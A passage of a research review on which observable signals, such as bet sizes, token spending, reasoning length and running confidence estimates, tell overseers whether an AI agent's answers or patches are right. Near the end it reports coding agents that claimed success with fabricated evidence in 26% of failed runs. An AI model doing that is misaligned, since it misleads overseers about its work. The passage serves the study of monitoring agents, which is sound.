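Under that rule, an agent stakes more when its claimed edge over the market is larger. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 picked the winning side much less often when they disagreed more with the market, while Gemini 3 and Claude Opus picked it about equally often at every level of disagreement. A larger stake from any of these four models would therefore not have indicated an answer more likely to be right. A large disagreement may mean that the model has found something the market missed, or that it has made a mistake.

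In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 58 forecasts that their own system, Raven-Agent, had made on Polymarket. Staking $10 on each forecast lost 10.7% of the money. Dividing the same total in proportion to the edge Raven-Agent claimed on each forecast lost 55.5%, so the larger stakes were on much worse bets.

They then had the system reject forecasts for reasons such as old market data or low confidence, which left 42. Equal stakes on these lost 4.7%, while staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, within set limits, gained 15.9%. The larger stakes now seemed to be on better bets. But the sample is small, and some of the events had not finished, so the researchers valued those bets at current prices. Raven-Agent's forecasts were also poor. On finished events, their average squared error was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%.

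In one case in Raven-Agent's records, the agent put an 82% chance on the oil price staying below $100 until the end of March, when the market put it at 35%. The agent rated its confidence "medium", but Kelly's formula gave a stake of 72.5% of its money because its estimate was so far above the market's. An overseer might reasonably see that gap as a reason to check the forecast.

*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) applies the distinction between discrimination and calibration to trading. Ranking trades by confidence requires good discrimination, and using confidence to size them also requires good calibration.

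Limiting the size of a position can affect results as much as the rule for choosing the position. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), buying shares on every buy signal from Claude lost 11.7% of the money spent. Allowing at most five open purchases of the same share cut the loss to 0.8%. The signals were identical, so the difference came from the limit, not the model's knowledge.

### Few independent events and informative prices

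Even a full analysis of the World Cup data would give only a rough estimate of how well stakes predict whether a bet wins. Grok bet on all 104 matches and won 70 times. With so few bets, the 95% interval for the AUROC of its stakes would extend about 0.12 in each direction. Adding the other agents' bets would help less than adding independent ones, because the agents mostly expected the same results. When all four agreed, they were right only about twice as often as they were wrong, so they shared many of their errors. KellyBench has a similar limitation because its 25 runs all cover the same season.

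Profit is a poor substitute for directly measuring whether an agent is right. Gu and colleagues also let Gemini 3's forecasts guide real bets on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200. A program set the stakes in proportion to the edge. The account grew by 80%, but by only 24% without the three best and three worst trades, and just 51% of its trades won. Many studies also omit information needed to judge a profit. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

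Market prices make it hard to tell whether a stake reflects the agent's own knowledge. An agent could copy the price, stake more on stronger favourites and be right more often on its larger bets. Its stakes would then predict whether it was right, but an overseer could learn as much from the price. To find out whether stakes add information, researchers would have to compare bets with similar prices and similar stated probabilities, and a single tournament provides very few of these. A coding agent has no market price to copy for its patches, so if it staked more on better patches, the information would have to come from somewhere else, such as its own assessment of the work or the difficulty of the task.

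## Time, tokens and effort spent on a task

An agent's logs record every token and tool call, so an overseer can see how much work went into a patch without asking. Unlike a large stake, a large amount of work is a poor sign that the agent is confident. The agent does the work before it has an answer, and a hard task usually takes more of it. It chooses its stake afterwards, when the task's difficulty should make the stake smaller.

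Suppose a coding agent works on 100 easy bugs, 100 medium ones and 100 hard ones. The table gives its chance of fixing each kind of bug after three different amounts of work.

| Bug | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Spending more tokens on any bug makes the agent more likely to fix it. If the agent spends 10,000 tokens on each easy bug, 20,000 on each medium one and 40,000 on each hard one, it fixes 85% of the easy bugs, 60% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. The patches that took the most tokens are then the least likely to be right, and ranking patches by most tokens spent predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.29. The overseer would do better to put more trust in patches that took fewer tokens, since the reverse ranking has an AUROC of 0.71. The extra work on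 hard bugs is still useful, because the agent would fix only 10% of them, instead of 40%, if the overseer limited it to 10,000 tokens per bug.

### The length of a model's reasoning

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether answers reached with shorter reasoning are more likely to be right, as eyewitnesses' quick identifications are. They used four reasoning models trained from versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. The models answered ten sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice, and stated their confidence under three prompts. The table gives average AUROCs over all the sets and prompts.

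| | Stated confidence | Shorter reasoning | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before reasoning training | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Four reasoning models | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

For the reasoning models, length was as good a guide to correctness as stated confidence. Devic and colleagues put the two signals on the same scale and added them, and the sum did best in 110 of 120 comparisons. Length therefore adds information beyond stated confidence.

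Length seems to measure more than difficulty. On 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, length still helped separate right answers from wrong ones within each level. Devic and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning contains more points where the model could easily have gone another way, often marked by words such as "maybe" and "wait". The number of such words predicted correctness about as well as length did, but it may just be another way to measure length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a count of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.81 for one model on mathematics, and 0.47 after he removed the effect of length.

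Althoubi also disputes the claim that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. On 500 open-ended mathematics problems, the AUROC of length averaged 0.87 for models that reasoned at length and 0.88 for models that did not. It was highest for Gemma 3 27B, which has had no reasoning training. He thinks the type of question explains the disagreement. Across his models, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where answers vary less in length.

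Another reason to be cautious about the scores from Devic and colleagues is that they let the models write at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If some models reached that limit before answering and the researchers marked those responses wrong, the longest responses would be wrong because of the limit.

The length of an agent's reasoning is more useful for ranking many answers than for judging one. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong answer came after 1.3 to 4.8 times as much reasoning as the median right one, depending on the questions, but the lengths for right and wrong answers still overlapped a great deal.

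### Long runs by coding and research agents

Coding agents also tend to work longer on the tasks they fail. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), solved tasks took 7.2 tool calls and 259,000 tokens on average, and unsolved ones took 13 calls and 698,000 tokens.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent took more steps in its failed runs than in its successful ones, with increases ranging from 14 to 112%. The effect sizes imply that predicting success from shorter run length would give an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78. That looks better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found when agents judged finished patches, but the tasks and agents were different.

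Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task, and the result reversed. Agents that solved a task took 44.0 steps on average, while those that failed took 39.6. The first comparison mixes easy tasks with hard ones, whereas this one mixes strong agents with weak ones, and strong agents may take more steps on every task, for example because they run more tests.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by running each of eight models four times on each task. They ranked the four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, the agents more often repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Spending is therefore a weak predictor of success when the agent and the task stay the same, which suggests that long runs are a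 bad sign mainly because they occur on hard tasks.

An overseer can still use run length to rank one agent's patches, since she may not know which tasks were hard for it. Experts' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with the number of tokens that Bai and colleagues' agents used (rank correlation 0.32). Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed changes to ten lines or fewer and human judges had expected it to take less than an hour.

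There is less evidence on research agents. In *TAEC* (2026), a simple agent that searched documents found about four fifths of its eventual right answers within two searches. This fits the pattern, but it doesn't show how often the longer searches failed. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that research agents often follow one lead before comparing it with others. The successful ones more often changed direction when a lead was weak. When the researchers made an agent explore several leads separately before choosing, its score on one benchmark rose from 46.7 to 60.0. An agent can therefore put a lot of effort into a single lead without having good evidence for it.

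### Confidence after each tool call

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents learn how likely they are to succeed as they work on a task. They gave five OpenAI models and five Anthropic models 499 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the task. It gave one more estimate after submitting its patch.

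All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. A well-calibrated agent may rightly grow more confident about one task, but its average estimate over many tasks should stay level, because it should lower its estimates on some tasks as it raises them on others. An agent that starts out overconfident and learns from what it sees should become less confident on average.

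For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off), the final estimate separated solved tasks from unsolved ones significantly better than the first estimate did. The Sonnet models' estimates got better at this during the early steps, then became worse than at the start. These models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed.

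For example, a model might start with 70% confidence on every task. After ten calls, its confidence might be 90% on the tasks it will solve and 75% on the others, which is a useful difference. After forty calls, it might be 95% and 93%, and most of the difference would be gone.

Several Sonnet models did much better when they reflected on the patch after submitting it, so an overseer using one of them would learn more by asking then than late in the run. The models that reasoned at length were no better than the others at predicting success or updating their predictions.

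### Carrying on after bad news

An agent that becomes more confident as it works has a reason to continue, even if its confidence is mistaken. An agent might also continue because it has already spent a lot of time and tokens, which is the sunk-cost fallacy. The overseer would see a long run in both cases.

Suppose a working patch is worth 100 credits and each attempt costs 15. The agent can fix 70% of bugs, and on those each attempt has a 40% chance of working. Its first attempt on a new bug therefore has a 28% chance of success and is worth 28 credits. Each failure makes it more likely that the bug is one the agent can't fix, so the chance drops to 23% for the second attempt, 18% for the third and 13% for the fourth. The fourth attempt is worth about 13 credits but costs 15, so the agent should stop after three failures. The 45 credits it has spent by then are gone whatever it does next,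 and the failures matter only as evidence about the bug. The rats that waited for water had to make a similar decision about when to stop.

People often keep putting resources into a failing course of action, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) describes and adapts a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw in which participants played an executive who had to divide research money between two parts of a company. They were most likely to keep funding a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. The division's prospects were the same whoever had chosen it, so a belief that it would recover cannot easily explain the difference. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found support for several causes, including personal responsibility and sunk costs.

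Barkett and colleagues gave a version of Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model first put $10 million into one of two divisions. After receiving that division's results, it split another $20 million between the two.

| Who made the first investment | Second investment after bad results | Second investment after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

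o4-mini cut its support after bad results, and cut it slightly more if it had made the first choice itself. Staw found the opposite in people. However, Staw's experiment is famous and the prompts kept much of its story, so o4-mini may have recognised the test and given the answer considered rational.

Other versions produced much more escalation. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years, and gave it an average of 69% of the new money. But the executive's stock options and reputation depended on the division, so supporting it could have been in the character's interest. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a simpler test, which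 presents a decision that now looks mistaken, says that either the model or someone else made it, and asks whether the model would change it. This test can detect a model's attachment to its own decisions, but not the effect of money already spent.

*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that most failed runs by coding agents continue long after success has become impossible. In 26% of failed runs, the agent ended up claiming success with fabricated evidence, so an overseer should not treat a long run as support for the agent's claim that the patch works. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2.

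This persistence doesn't show that the agents continue because of the tokens they have already used. An agent usually loses nothing by using more tokens, so even a 1% chance of success is reason enough to continue. The agents may also believe that they are getting closer, as the Sonnet models' rising estimates suggest.

People seem to be better than reasoning models at giving up on a particular problem. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared the two on the same visual puzzles. Among people who tried the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, though some people gave up after a few moves and others worked for a long time and still failed. The models' failed attempts had longer reasoning than their successful ones. The pattern was similar on a set of intuitive reasoning problems, but on a third task, whether the models' failed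 attempts were longer depended on the method of analysis. A long attempt may therefore be a mild sign of success for a person but a sign of failure for a model, even on the same problem.

An overseer could test a coding agent for the sunk-cost fallacy by stopping it partway through a failing run and giving the unfinished patch and test results to two fresh copies. The overseer would tell one copy that the work so far had used 20,000 tokens, and the other 500,000. Each copy would state its chance of success and then choose whether to spend more tokens on another attempt. Heavy use without success suggests a hard bug, so the second copy should, if anything, be less willing to continue. If it gave the same chance of success as the first copy but was more willing to continue, the tokens already used would be the likely reason.
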